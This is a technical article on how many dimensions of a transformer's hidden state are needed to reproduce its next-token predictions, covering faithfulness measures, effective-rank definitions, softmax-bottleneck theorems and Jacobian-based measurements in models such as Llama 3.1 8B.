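# How many dimensions of a transformer's hidden state are needed to reproduce its next-token predictions

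## Hidden states, next-token predictions and ways to count dimensions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that could come next. For each token it holds a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. In a mid-sized model this vector has about four thousand entries. Several lines of research suggest that only a few directions in that space affect the next-token prediction. If that were true in a strong sense, one could replace a hidden state in the middle of the model with a much shorter list of numbers without changing the predictions. How short the list can be depends on how one decides that predictions are unchanged and how one counts dimensions, and researchers use several incompatible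 methods for each.

### From token to prediction

Llama 3.1 8B, one of three models that Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, analysed, has 32 layers and a width of d = 4,096. Like most language models it is "decoder-only", which means that each position has access to itself and to earlier positions but never to later ones. A lookup table, the embedding, first turns each token into a vector of d numbers. Each layer then computes two corrections to this vector and adds them on. Attention computes its correction from the hidden states at this and earlier positions, and the feed-forward network computes its own from this position alone. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ as

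h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Since layers only add to the hidden state, its value at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is usually called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself; each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another.

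After the last layer a normalisation step rescales the vector, and the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, multiplies it. The result is one score per token. These scores are the logits. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

The unembedding matrix has only d columns, so the logits can vary in at most d directions however large the vocabulary is.

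A hidden state in a middle layer can also affect later predictions, because attention at later positions computes keys and values from it. The keys help decide how much weight a position gets, and the values carry the content that attention passes on, so the state at token 10 can affect the prediction after token 500. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, point out that training therefore shapes each state to reduce both the error of its own prediction and the errors at all later positions. They built a transformer that uses separate streams for predicting the next token and for supplying information to later positions. At 1.7 billion parameters, its validation loss was 2.390, against 2.458 for the standard design. A control with the extra computation but without the separation reached 2.410, so most of the gain seems to come from the computation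 and about 0.02 from the separation.

The dimension count depends on whether a hidden state uses the same directions for predicting the next token and for helping with later predictions. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two possibilities. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features for later use even where they are irrelevant to the present token. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help now are the same ones that help later. Pre-caching would mean that a state carries directions its own prediction doesn't need. Compressing only the last position's state could remove these directions without changing the next token, but compressing every position would damage later predictions.

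### Measures of faithfulness

Suppose an experimenter alters a hidden state and runs the rest of the model. The simplest check is next-token agreement, the share of positions at which the altered model and the original rank the same token first. KL divergence compares the full distributions instead. With p for the original's probabilities and q for the altered model's, its value at one position is

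KL = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) ),

and papers usually report the average over positions. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat.

Top-token agreement and KL divergence can differ sharply on how closely an altered model matches the original. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the altered model gives 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Both models rank the first token highest, so agreement is perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.97 nats. Sampling from the altered model would produce one of the other two tokens about two-thirds of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the original. The top token can also change when the KL divergence is very small. If the original gives 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and the altered model gives 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, the top token changes, but the KL divergence is only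 0.0003 nats.

Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, proves that the top token cannot change while the KL divergence is below m²/2, where m is the gap between the two highest probabilities in the original distribution. The confident distribution above has a gap of 0.97, so its threshold is 0.47 nats. The altered model exceeds that threshold without changing its top token, which shows that the condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For the undecided distribution, the threshold is only 0.00005 nats. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the two highest probabilities are close, which is also where the top token is most likely to change.

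The same average KL divergence can also correspond to different numbers of changed tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. The flip rate, which is one minus next-token agreement, grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, because a small shift in the logits changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the shift, whereas KL grows with its square. The factor in front of the square root varied fourfold across models and texts. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences |p(v) − q(v)|, tracked the flip rate much more closely, with a median of 1.05 flips per unit of total variation. None of Felicio's nine kinds of perturbation forces hidden states into a few dimensions, so the 1.05 may not hold in bottleneck experiments,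 but the warning about comparing KL figures from different texts probably still applies.

Perplexity, by contrast, measures how well a model predicts the text that actually follows. Sebastian Raschka defines it as the exponential of the average next-token loss, where the loss at a position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The perplexity ratio divides the altered model's perplexity by the original's, so 1 means that perplexity did not change. If the text followed the original model's probabilities, the ratio would be the exponential of the average KL divergence, or about 2.6 for the three-token example. Real text doesn't follow them exactly, so better predictions of some tokens can cancel out worse predictions of others. *Gated Subspace Inference for Transformer Acceleration* (Thomas, 2026) describes a way to speed up models by replacing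 most hidden states with a low-dimensional approximation. In one setting on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the perplexity ratio was 0.991, a slight improvement, even though about one top token in seventy differed from the original model's.

Experimenters normally take all these measurements on a fixed text, giving both models the same preceding tokens. Free generation is a stricter test, because one changed token alters the input for every token after it. In Thomas's test of OPT 6.7B, another open model, agreement was 98.8 percent on fixed text but only 20 percent in a 50-token continuation.

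### Counting directions

The individual entries of a hidden state have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Counting how many of the 4,096 entries are large is therefore of little use. One has to count directions instead, and the standard tool for that is the singular value decomposition.

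The hidden states of n tokens form the rows of an n-by-d matrix. The singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the direction along which the rows extend furthest, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Each direction has a singular value σ that measures how far the rows extend along it. Subtracting the average state first makes the directions the principal components of the data, and each squared singular value is then proportional to the variance along its component. Without this subtraction, the mean direction dominates the spectrum and makes the dimension counts smaller, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) observes for text embeddings.

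Exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so it is at most the smaller of n and d. A direction that contains only a trace of rounding noise counts as much as one that carries half the variance. Softer counts are meant to correct this.

A common way to count dimensions is to take the number of components needed to hold 90 percent of the variance. This is the smallest k for which the k largest squared singular values make up at least 0.9 of the total. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), on models for tabular data, uses this definition. No theory justifies the threshold, and *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) includes the 80 and 90 percent rules among the simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb.

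Effective rank needs no threshold. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it in 2007. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that the shares p₁, p₂, … add up to one, and take the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ).

The effective rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only when all nonzero singular values are equal. Many later authors compute the shares from squared singular values, which is equivalent to applying the same definition to the covariance matrix of the data instead of the data itself. Thomas uses the unsquared values and Fernando and Guitchounts use the squared ones, but they all call the result effective rank.

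The participation ratio also works on the squared values:

participation ratio = (Σ σᵢ²)² / Σ σᵢ⁴.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) interprets it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the spectrum. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that it never exceeds the effective rank of the same squared values, and that the two match when K values are equal and the rest are zero.

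A made-up spectrum with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1 shows how much the choice matters. The squared values sum to 199, and the leading direction accounts for 100 of that, or just over half the variance.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 3.9 |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | about 20 |
| Components for 80% of variance | 61 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 81 |
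| Effective rank, unsquared singular values | about 88 |
| Exact rank | 100 |

Depending on the formula, one could reasonably call this matrix four-dimensional or hundred-dimensional. The participation ratio is low because squaring the variances lets the one large direction dominate, while entropy gives more weight to the many small ones. Papers also define "effective rank" differently. *DOTResize* (2025) uses it for the number of components needed to pass 99 percent of the variance, which would be 99 here, and *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses it for the participation ratio. Below, effective rank always means the entropy-based quantity.

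One cannot safely use these soft counts as the number of directions to keep. In the example, the 20 leading directions, the number suggested by the squared effective rank, hold only 60 percent of the variance. Del Giudice makes the same point with a three-dimensional ellipsoid that has an effective dimensionality of exactly two but is not a flat disc. The tutorial also distinguishes effective dimensionality from intrinsic dimensionality, which is the dimension of the possibly curved surface on which the data lie. Points along a spiral, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of one, though no single straight direction captures them.

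### Four questions behind "low rank"

"The hidden state is low-rank" can mean several things, and a small dimension count in one sense implies little about the counts in the others.

A claim about dimension may refer to how many dimensions the hidden states occupy. The matrix being measured is then the collection of hidden states, and the answer depends on the texts used to produce them. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measures activations this way, giving their effective rank as a fraction of the width.

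A dimension count may also concern how many directions in the hidden state affect the output at a given point. This count uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output number with respect to each entry of the hidden state. Its singular values give the factors by which small pushes along the corresponding directions are scaled in the output, so a push along a direction with a singular value of zero has no effect to first order. Fernando and Guitchounts compute such a matrix for each layer and multiply the matrices together to follow a small push through to the last layer. The local rank is the number of independent directions at one hidden state along which a small change alters the output, either at all or by more than a stated threshold. These directions may differ from one input to the next, so one also needs a pooled rank, which counts the independent directions that matter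 for at least some inputs. If each of a hundred inputs has one such direction, and all hundred directions are independent, the local rank is one at each input and the pooled rank is a hundred.

The dimensions that hold most of a hidden state's variance need not be the ones that affect the model's predictions. For example, suppose a hidden state has two entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the logits depend only on the second. The first entry holds 99.99 percent of the variance, but deleting it would not change any prediction.

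Shrinking a working model requires knowing how many dimensions it must keep to run unchanged. The test is a bottleneck that reduces the hidden state to k numbers, with k smaller than d, before the model continues as usual. The practical rank is the smallest k that reaches a stated level of agreement with the original model, so it depends on that level. It can be well above the effective rank of the states. In GPT-J, whose width is 4,096, Thomas measured effective ranks of 83 or less at the sampled layers, using the unsquared definition, which gives the higher figures. But when the linear maps throughout the model received only the 128 leading directions of their input, next-token agreement fell to 71 percent. With 256 directions, it was 98.6 percent.

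Finally, one can leave the model unchanged and train a lens, a separate map from a middle layer's hidden state directly to a next-token prediction. The map is usually affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and its rank is the number of directions of the state it uses. The lens has an easier task than the rest of the model, because it predicts one token from one position and does not have to supply keys and values for later ones. Training can also fit it to whichever directions are easiest to read. Lombardo and colleagues, who use lenses to trace where predictive information lies in each layer, say explicitly that a good low-rank lens shows only that a linear readout can compress the predictive information, not that the hidden state is low-rank.

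## What the theorems guarantee about low-dimensional prediction

The final step of a language model limits how many dimensions its predictions can span. The model's log-probabilities in many contexts form a table with one row per context and one column per vocabulary token. The corresponding table of logits has rank at most d, because the unembedding matrix has only d columns, one for each dimension of the hidden state. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number, the log of the softmax denominator, from every entry in a row, which raises the rank by at most one. The log-probabilities therefore have rank at most d + 1, however many contexts the table covers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this limit is 4,097, compared with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

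### The softmax bottleneck

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They proved that if the true log-probabilities of a language have rank above d + 1, no model with an ordinary softmax head of width d can match them in every context. They also hypothesised that natural language is high-rank, since it seems implausible that a few hundred basic meanings, added and subtracted in different proportions, could produce everything people say. They could not test this directly because the true distribution is unknown. Their main evidence was that averaging the probabilities from several softmaxes, which removes the limit, improved the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard test text, from 51.1 to 47.7.

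More recent evidence suggests otherwise. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training text. Izzo counted how often each token followed about 84,000 contexts in that text, then fitted logits directly to these frequencies, without a transformer. The logits had rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They matched the frequencies far more closely than even the largest Pythia model did, so the width of the output layer doesn't seem to be what keeps these models from matching their data. The sample is small compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank fit would be as close on a larger sample.

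For a bottleneck in a middle layer, the softmax result gives an upper bound on the number of dimensions needed, but no lower bound. If k numbers replaced the vector that enters the unembedding, and a linear map expanded them again, the log-probabilities would have rank at most k + 1. But the layers after a middle layer are nonlinear, so they can bend a k-dimensional set of states until it spans many more dimensions. The curve (t, t², t³), for example, spans three dimensions although the single number t fixes each point on it. The mixture of softmaxes relies on the same effect. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Lost in Backpropagation* that the Jacobian of any output layer that starts from d numbers has rank at most d, even if the layer's log-probabilities over many contexts have a much higher rank.

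### Two dimensions for the top token

The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on how much of the distribution a prediction must preserve. Godey and Artzi prove that two are enough to get the top token and its probability right, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Their construction places the vectors of all V tokens at different points on a unit circle. Each logit is then the length α of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between the state and the token's vector. If the hidden state points in the direction of one token's vector, that token gets a logit of α and all others get less. At α = 0 every token has probability 1/V, and as α grows the chosen token's probability rises continuously towards 1, so each probability in between is reached at some α. One dimension is not enough, because on a line only the two outermost tokens could ever come first.

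The construction is fragile. With 100,000 evenly spaced tokens, the cosine for a neighbouring token is only about two billionths below 1, so α has to be around 500 million to give the top token a lead of one logit. The second and third most likely tokens are the top token's neighbours on the circle regardless of context, so the rest of the distribution can be badly wrong.

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, extend the count to distributions with several likely tokens. They prove that a width of 2k is enough to represent every distribution that divides its probability equally among k tokens. The circle is the case k = 1. The classical construction behind their proof puts the tokens on the curve (t, t², …, t²ᵏ), with a different value of t for each token. The entries of a hidden state then act as the coefficients of a polynomial, and each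 token's logit is the value of that polynomial at its t. To select k tokens with values t₁ to tₖ, take

−(t − t₁)² (t − t₂)² ··· (t − tₖ)².

This polynomial is zero at the selected tokens and negative at all the others, so the selected tokens share the highest logit. Scaling up the hidden state drives the other tokens' probabilities towards zero. The polynomial's constant term has no entry in the hidden state, but adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax. A hundred equally likely continuations therefore take 200 dimensions. Zucchet and colleagues find that the width must grow by a further factor of about log(V/k) if the hidden states are only approximately right, as they are in a real model.

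Basri and Jacobs (2026) show in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random unembedding matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. These results may partly explain Izzo's good fit, since a context with only one or two recorded continuations needs very few dimensions.

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer of width 576 on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol, a task for which two dimensions would suffice. The model learned the task with about 1,000 symbols, but with 131,072 symbols it did not converge at any learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the output layer, which in the trained language models they examined removes 95 to 99 percent of the training signal's norm before it reaches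 the earlier layers. They also trained eight transformers of width 4,096 that differed only in the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. After 11 billion tokens, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 42.0 percent at rank 32 and 50.8 percent at full rank. A model trained with a narrow output layer can therefore perform much worse than the limit on width alone requires. These results do not show how far a model already trained at full width can be compressed.

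### Smooth coordinates near one hidden state

In a trained model, the token vectors and the layers between the middle and the output are already set. The function f maps a hidden state h in a middle layer to the next-token probabilities, with the rest of the context held fixed.

The constant rank theorem is a standard result in multivariable calculus, with nothing in it specific to language models. Suppose f is continuously differentiable and its Jacobian has the same rank r at every point in some neighbourhood of a state h₀. Then, possibly in a smaller neighbourhood, one can write

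f(h) = g(c(h)),

where c is a smooth map from the hidden state to r numbers and g is a smooth map from those r numbers to the output. This is a local factorisation. Near h₀ the whole prediction passes through r coordinates, and any movement that leaves them unchanged leaves the prediction unchanged too.

The proof takes the coordinates from the outputs themselves. Because the Jacobian has rank r at h₀, some r of the output numbers have linearly independent gradients there. Let x stand for these r outputs. Now add d − r further coordinates y, linear in h, so that x and y together have an invertible Jacobian at h₀. By the inverse function theorem, (x, y) is then a valid coordinate system near h₀. In this system f sends (x, y) to (x, q(x, y)), where q contains all the remaining outputs. Its Jacobian has two rows of blocks:

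- the identity matrix, followed by zeros
- ∂q/∂x, followed by ∂q/∂y

The first row of blocks already has rank r. If ∂q/∂y were nonzero anywhere nearby, the total rank would exceed r there, which contradicts the hypothesis. So q does not depend on y, and x alone determines every output.

Any smooth factorisation needs at least r coordinates, because by the chain rule the rank of f cannot exceed the number of intermediate coordinates. The theorem does not provide a way to compute c with little computation. In the proof, c consists of r of the model's own outputs, so computing it requires running the rest of the model.

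These coordinates are usually curved. For example, suppose a hidden state h has three entries and f(h) = sigmoid(h₁·h₂), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Since f depends only on the product h₁·h₂, that single coordinate is enough. At h = (1, 2, 5), the gradient points along (2, 1, 0). Someone who knew only this gradient would keep the linear coordinate 2h₁ + h₂, which equals 4 at that point.

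| Hidden state | 2h₁ + h₂ | h₁·h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 5) | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (2, 1, 5) | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0, 4, 5) | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |

Moving from the first state to the second changes the linear coordinate but not the output, while moving from the first to the third changes the output but not the linear coordinate. At (2, 1, 5) the gradient points along (1, 2, 0), so these two states each have a local rank of one but a pooled rank of two, and a linear bottleneck must keep two numbers to reproduce the output near both. If the output were the sigmoid of the squared length of h, one curved coordinate would determine it everywhere, but a linear bottleneck would need all d dimensions to reproduce it.

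### Why the exact rank is close to the full width

The hypothesis of constant rank is easy to satisfy in real models, and the difficulty is instead the value of r. A small enough change in the hidden state never lowers the rank. If a function is also analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, it has its maximum rank everywhere except on a set of measure zero. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual parts of a transformer are analytic if its activation function is. In the sigmoid example, the hypothesis fails only where h₁ and h₂ are both zero.

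Suppose that, at the last layer, the vector entering the unembedding changes by δ. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, 2026) proves that the probabilities stay the same if and only if δ changes every logit by the same amount. For a nonzero δ, this requires some combination of the unembedding's columns to be constant over the entire vocabulary. That is very unlikely in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 such columns with about 128,000 trained numbers in each. The softmax head by itself therefore has rank d, the full dimension of the hidden state.

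The final normalisation removes only one or two of the hidden state's d dimensions. Llama divides the state by its root-mean-square size, so rescaling the state has no effect, and d − 1 directions remain. GPT-2 and GPT-J use layer normalisation, which first subtracts the mean of the entries. Adding the same number to every entry then has no effect either, and d − 2 directions remain. Strictly speaking, one more direction remains in both cases, because implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so rescaling still has a slight effect.

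Moving back to a middle layer changes the result little. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) extends the calculation by multiplying by the Jacobian of all the layers in between. At the position whose next token is being predicted, each sublayer adds its output to the state, so its Jacobian is the identity plus another matrix. This sum loses rank only if the other matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly −1, which generically does not happen. Practical evidence also suggests that models use their full output width. The post *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* explains how Finlayson and colleagues used the softmax bottleneck to find the hidden width of models that outsiders can only query. Their method works only if the outputs span about d dimensions.

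Taken literally, local factorisation allows a bottleneck only one or two dimensions narrower than the original state. Any much smaller width r depends on the threshold below which we ignore a direction.

### Thresholds and their cost

Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, derives the matrix to which such a threshold would naturally apply. If the vector entering the unembedding W moves by a small δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is

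KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W,

where p is the vector of probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. The error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the length of δ. Each eigenvalue of G measures how sensitive the prediction is to movement in one direction. Zhang notes that G can have full rank even though the vocabulary is much larger than d, and regards the unevenness of its eigenvalues as the more important property.

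Ed-dib, Datbayev and Aboussalah (2024) face the same problem in *GeLoRA* with a related matrix that describes sensitivity to a model's parameters instead of its hidden states. This matrix almost surely has full rank, but many of its eigenvalues are often tiny, so they count only the eigenvalues above a cutoff, and the result depends on the cutoff they choose. They also prove that the intrinsic dimension of a transformer block's outputs cannot exceed the highest rank that the block's Jacobian reaches on any input. If that rank is close to d, this bound rules out almost nothing.

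With an absolute threshold on G, the count also depends on how confident the model is. The eigenvalues of diag(p) − ppᵀ sum to 1 − Σp², which is 0.67 for three equally likely tokens and 0.04 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The exact rank is the same in both cases, but far fewer directions may pass the threshold when the model is confident.

Small eigenvalues can also add up. Suppose 4,000 directions each have an eigenvalue of 0.0001, and a projection moves the state by one unit along every one of them. Each direction contributes only 0.00005 nats, but together they contribute 0.2 nats, four times as much as a single direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1.

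One can derive an approximate factorisation with an explicit error term in a few steps. Let z(h) be the logits as a function of the middle-layer state, and let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of its Jacobian at h₀. Keep the part of h − h₀ that lies along the first k singular directions, and call the discarded part e. Suppose h lies within a distance R of h₀, and the Jacobian changes by at most M per unit of distance. On the straight line between the shortened state and the original one, the Jacobian then differs from its value at h₀ by at most M·R. Therefore

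size of the change in the logits ≤ (σₖ₊₁ + M·R) × size of e.

The first term in the bracket comes from the threshold, and the second comes from curvature. Widening the bottleneck lowers σₖ₊₁ but does not change M or R, so it reduces the curvature term only by leaving less of the state in e. If the rank is exactly k, σₖ₊₁ is zero, but the curvature term remains because the projection uses straight coordinates where the theorem uses curved ones. This term can be large. In the sigmoid example with h₀ = (1, 2, 5), projecting the state (0, 4, 5) onto the gradient direction changes a probability from 0.50 to 0.88, a KL divergence of 0.43 nats, even though σ₂ is zero.

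The bound on the logits also limits the KL divergence. No eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ exceeds ½, so the KL divergence is at most a quarter of the squared change in the logits. Together with Mirzanejad's result that the top token cannot change while the KL divergence is below m²/2, this guarantees the same top token whenever

(σₖ₊₁ + M·R) × size of e < √2 · m,

where m is the gap between the two highest probabilities. In a deep network M may be very large, and then the guarantee covers only states extremely close to h₀. Differences between the hidden states of real texts need not be small in this sense, so a low thresholded rank at individual states does not establish that a narrow linear bottleneck will work across many of them.

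### Summaries that suffice in every context

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives a condition that covers all contexts at once. A list of k numbers computed from the context is "predictive sufficient" if the correct next-token distribution is a function of those numbers alone. Suppose such a list exists and its covariance matrix is positive definite, so that none of the numbers is a fixed linear function of the others. Then a state of width k can reach the lowest next-token loss possible at any width, though it may need a nonlinear readout. Any invertible linear transformation of the k numbers works equally well.

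Hong also calculates the added loss when a state is not sufficient. If contexts with different correct distributions share a state, the best prediction a readout can make is their average. Suppose two equally common contexts share a state, and the probabilities of two tokens are 0.9 and 0.1 in one context and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. The best prediction is then 0.5 for each token, which adds 0.37 nats to the average loss. A bottleneck can therefore drop coordinates that never affect the next-token distribution without increasing the loss, but dropping any others increases it. Hong defines "correct" by the true distribution of the text, but the same argument works with a trained model's own predictions as the target. The argument covers only the next token, so a coordinate that can be dropped without increasing this loss may still matter for later tokens, as in pre-caching.

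The theorem takes k as given and does not imply that k is small for language. If the readout can be any function, one number is always enough. There are finitely many contexts up to a given length, so one could number them all and use a lookup table to turn each number into a full distribution. Hong's definition permits this because it hardly restricts the readout. Hong seems to overlook this in an example about a language in which each token depends only on the previous one, stating that a single number suffices only if all the next-token distributions lie on a line. That is true for linear readouts but not in general. A minimum width is meaningful only if the readout is restricted, for example to linear functions or to the remaining layers of an existing model.

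### Different prompts, different states

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token of a decoder-only transformer, which may appear to rule out compression. The theorem assumes analytic components, a finite vocabulary and context length, and random initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density. It holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

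For two given prompts, the squared distance between their final states is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is not zero everywhere by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. Randomly initialised weights therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent does not move them into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state.

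The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers use finite precision, so collisions, where different prompts produce the same state, are unavoidable. A state of 4,096 entries with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantisation among the ways to produce collisions.

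Even in exact arithmetic, the result is compatible with low-dimensional prediction, because states can be distinct without filling many dimensions. In the sigmoid example, the states (1, 2, 5) and (2, 1, 5) are different but give the same output. Because a real model's output layer has full rank, different final states almost always give different probabilities, but the difference may be far too small to matter. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, projecting their states onto a randomly chosen line would almost surely keep them all distinct, although the rest of the model could not produce sensible predictions from the projected states.

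## How many directions change the prediction at a single hidden state

The exact local rank is close to the full width, so researchers compute the derivatives of the output at one hidden state and use a soft count, such as the effective rank, to estimate how many directions account for most of the sensitivity. Most of the measurements below find between three and about 130 directions. An estimate that pools many inputs is close to two thousand, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

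### From a hidden state to the output

Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients for training, can compute the Jacobian. Forward mode runs the rest of the model while tracking how fast each intermediate result changes as the state moves along a chosen direction δ. One run gives the product Jδ, the first-order change in the output, so running it for all d coordinate directions gives every column of J. Reverse mode works backwards from one output number and gives one row per run.

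For one hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian J of the logits with respect to the state has more than 500 million entries and takes 4,096 forward-mode runs to compute, so many studies avoid building it. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly small rewordings of a prompt affect the next token, and computed only the product Jδ for each rewording tested, where δ is the resulting change in the hidden state.

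One can also build the matrix by multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers. In a model with layers 0 to 31, the matrix from the input of layer ℓ to the final hidden state is

P(ℓ) = J(31) · J(30) ··· J(ℓ).

Small differences in how much each layer stretches different directions compound over many layers. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and every layer multiplies the first by 1.2 and leaves the second unchanged. The effective rank of one layer's Jacobian, computed from the squared singular values, is 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. After 32 layers, a change to the first entry has grown 342-fold and the effective rank is 1.0001, although a change to the second entry keeps its original size. A low effective rank across many layers can therefore mean that a few directions grew enormously while the others did not shrink.

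Real layers are less closely aligned. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 directions that each layer of Llama 3.1 8B writes to most strongly with the 64 that the next layer responds to most strongly. The overlap was no greater than chance, except for a small rise at the final layer.

### Effective rank falls as more layers join the product

In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found an effective rank of about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. The product of all 42 layers of Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model of width 2,560, had an effective rank of 5.9. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, they found that the effective rank of the full product was about 326 at random initialisation and about 42 after training.

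The paper describes the trained OLMo figure as two orders of magnitude below initialisation, but this seems to compare all 32 layers after training with a single layer before it, which had an effective rank of about 4,006. Comparing the full products of all 32 layers gives a factor of eight, from 326 before training to 42 after. The true factor could be larger, because the calculation for these products kept only the 512 largest singular values at each step, so no result could exceed 512. The 326 may therefore be too low, as may the 436 for Llama's last layer, which was truncated in the same way. Truncation probably matters less for the trained full products, which are far below 512. Their figures are still rough, since a second calculation in the same paper gives 55.5 for the trained OLMo instead of 42.

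That second calculation also tests where the low rank comes from. A rotation can put any layer's Jacobian into triangular form, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal and other entries only above it. The entries above the diagonal feed one direction into another. When Fernando and Guitchounts deleted these entries in every layer of Llama, the effective rank of the full product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. When they instead replaced the entries with random numbers of the same total size, it rose to 216. Most of the narrowing therefore depends on structure that the model acquired in training, since multiplying 32 matrices does not by itself produce such a low rank.

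Fernando and Guitchounts computed the 6.7 by averaging each layer's Jacobian over 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and multiplying the averages, so it is not quite a local rank as defined earlier. If moving the hidden state along some direction raises an output for half the inputs and lowers it equally for the rest, the average effect is zero, even though the direction affects the output at every state. The product therefore describes the response that many inputs share and may miss directions that matter for particular inputs.

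They also passed the last token's state through each layer without the earlier tokens. Attention then has only one position, so its weight is always one. When earlier tokens are present, changing a hidden state also changes how much weight attention gives to each earlier position, and these Jacobians leave out that effect.

The product ends at the final hidden state rather than the logits, so it gives equal weight to equally large movements of that state, whether or not they change any probability. The two-entry example also shows why a value of 6.7 does not mean that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions "survive", as the paper puts it.

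Only the later factors of the product apply to a bottleneck in the middle of the model. Fernando and Guitchounts plot the effective ranks for starting points in the middle layers but don't state the values. They write that the steepest fall comes in the early layers, which suggests that a middle layer retains well over seven directions. The figures of 6.7 and 5.9 apply to a push at the very start of the model and are probably too low for a middle layer, even by the paper's own measure.

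### Weighting logit changes by probability

The pullback Fisher matrix replaces the size of the movement with its effect on the predicted distribution. For the vector that enters the unembedding, Zhang's matrix G already does this. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry it back to an earlier layer by multiplying it on both sides by the Jacobian J of the layers in between:

G(ℓ) = JᵀGJ.

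The calculation is easier to follow for a single push δ. The Jacobian turns δ into a change of the final vector, and the unembedding turns that into a change c(v) in the logit of each token v. One then subtracts the average change, weighting each token by its probability, and squares what is left:

KL ≈ ½ Σ p(v) (c(v) − c̄)², with c̄ = Σ p(u) c(u).

The KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes under the model's probabilities, so changes to the logits of very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing. If three tokens are equally likely and a push raises the second token's logit by 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.0011 nats. If the probabilities are instead 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same push gives only about 0.00005 nats. Measured by a plain Jacobian to the logits, the push would have the same size in both cases.

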